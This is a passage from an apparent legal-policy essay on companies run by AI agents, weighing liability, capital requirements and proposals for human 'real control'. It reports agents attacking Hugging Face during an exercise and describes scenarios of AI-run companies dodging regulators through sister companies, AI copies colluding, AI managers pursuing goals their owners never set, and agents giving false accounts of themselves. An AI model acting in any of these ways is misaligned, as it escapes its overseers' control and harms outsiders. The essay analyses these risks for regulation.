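The deterrent works only if the A-corp has enough to lose. Suppose a fraud would bring in 1 million and carries a 60 per cent chance of a judgment for 3 million. An A-corp with assets of 2 million expects to lose 1.2 million (0.6 × 2 million), so it refrains. One with assets of 1 million expects to lose 600,000, so it commits the fraud. A-corps would therefore need capital or insurance for much the same reasons as self-driving subsidiaries do.

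The proposal also assumes that AIs have long-term goals that money or computing power can serve, which does not fit the tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass an exercise, and a company's balance sheet the following year would not have mattered to most of them. Anthropic's shopkeeper gave resources away. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib could answer that competition would eventually eliminate A-corps run by such agents. However, competition removes companies that lose money, including generous ones, but leaves in place those that cause harm nobody traces to them. It would also be slow to remove companies with a flaw that appears once in a century.

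If the A-corp did work, liability would protect outsiders, but shareholders would still have the old problem of controlling their managers, the reverse of what Armour and Eidenmüller predicted. *How to Count AIs* expects an A-corp's goals to match those of its senior AI managers, which may differ from the owners' goals. Such managers might avoid injuring strangers in order to preserve their resources, yet spend those resources on projects the owners never wanted.

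The proposal deals with regulatory competition better than the rule about where managers work. It argues that governments can enforce requirements at points AI businesses cannot avoid, such as access to American customers and computing power. A company registered in the Marshall Islands would still need both. The proposal also argues that voluntary adoption would probably not be enough, so the law would have to require A-corps, whereas Delaware's AIC is optional.

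### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel, of Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, want to prevent companies run by AI. In their scenario, as Markovic describes it, thousands of machine corporations, or M-corps, register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges and moves whatever assets it can to existing or newly created sister companies.

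LoPucki had already warned that AI-run companies could survive a ban by copying themselves into other jurisdictions. Hoel and Aguirre's scenario also undermines the deterrent that A-corps depend on. Suppose 1,000 companies run by copies of one model pursue a common goal and hold 100,000 each. One of them breaks the law and earns the group 1 million. The group still gains 900,000 if a court can take only that company's assets, but it could lose up to 100 million if the court can take the assets of all 1,000.

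Zucca's proposal to combine the liability of companies under common control would help when one person owns them all. It is harder to apply when the companies have different owners and only their software shares a goal, because a court would have to find that separate copies of the software were cooperating, perhaps without the owners' knowledge. *How to Count AIs* identifies this difficulty in its discussion of thick identity, but a certificate for each A-corp would not reveal a goal that several A-corps share.

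Hoel and Aguirre expect an M-corp to break a rule whenever the likely profit exceeds the likely fine. This is a version of the fidelity assumption, because the danger comes from software that pursues profit too well. They also expect some AIs to use any rights they receive to gain more, a goal no owner would have set. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, points out that the many rights companies have gained over the centuries include spending money to influence elections. An AI in charge of a company could use these rights too. Both fears assume that AIs act with a steady purpose, and the evidence for that is mixed so far. Agents have cooperated in large numbers, as at Hugging Face, but some agents running businesses have made mistakes such as ordering too many candles.

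Under Hoel and Aguirre's proposal, no company could register or do business in a country unless a named person had "real control" of it and answered for its conduct. They also want:

- a national register that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor
- a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read
- more liability for developers of opaque agents
- international anti-money-laundering standards that could cut M-corps off from banks

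The ban on unreadable reasoning is meant to make a company's intent easier to prove. That proof usually depends on the company's employees, but evidence of an M-corp's intentions would be spread across millions or billions of documents. For civil claims, Delaware's presumption of intent is a simpler solution, because the victim would not need to search those documents. Readable reasoning would still help an owner find out what her software is trying to do, although an agent's explanation of itself can be false.

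Markovic writes that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how far a country could restrict companies formed abroad, or how to stop people from selling their services as the accountable human. The nominee directors LoPucki describes show how cheap such services can be. A bank that had to verify who could actually stop a company's software might detect some nominees, and denying an M-corp a bank account would hurt it more than striking it off a foreign register.

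The requirement of "real control" is the hardest to meet if an AI has goals of its own. OpenAI had human directors, managers and engineers in July 2026, and its agents attacked Hugging Face anyway. A responsible human cannot promise that the software will obey, so a court could fairly judge that person only on their own decisions, such as how much access to give the software.
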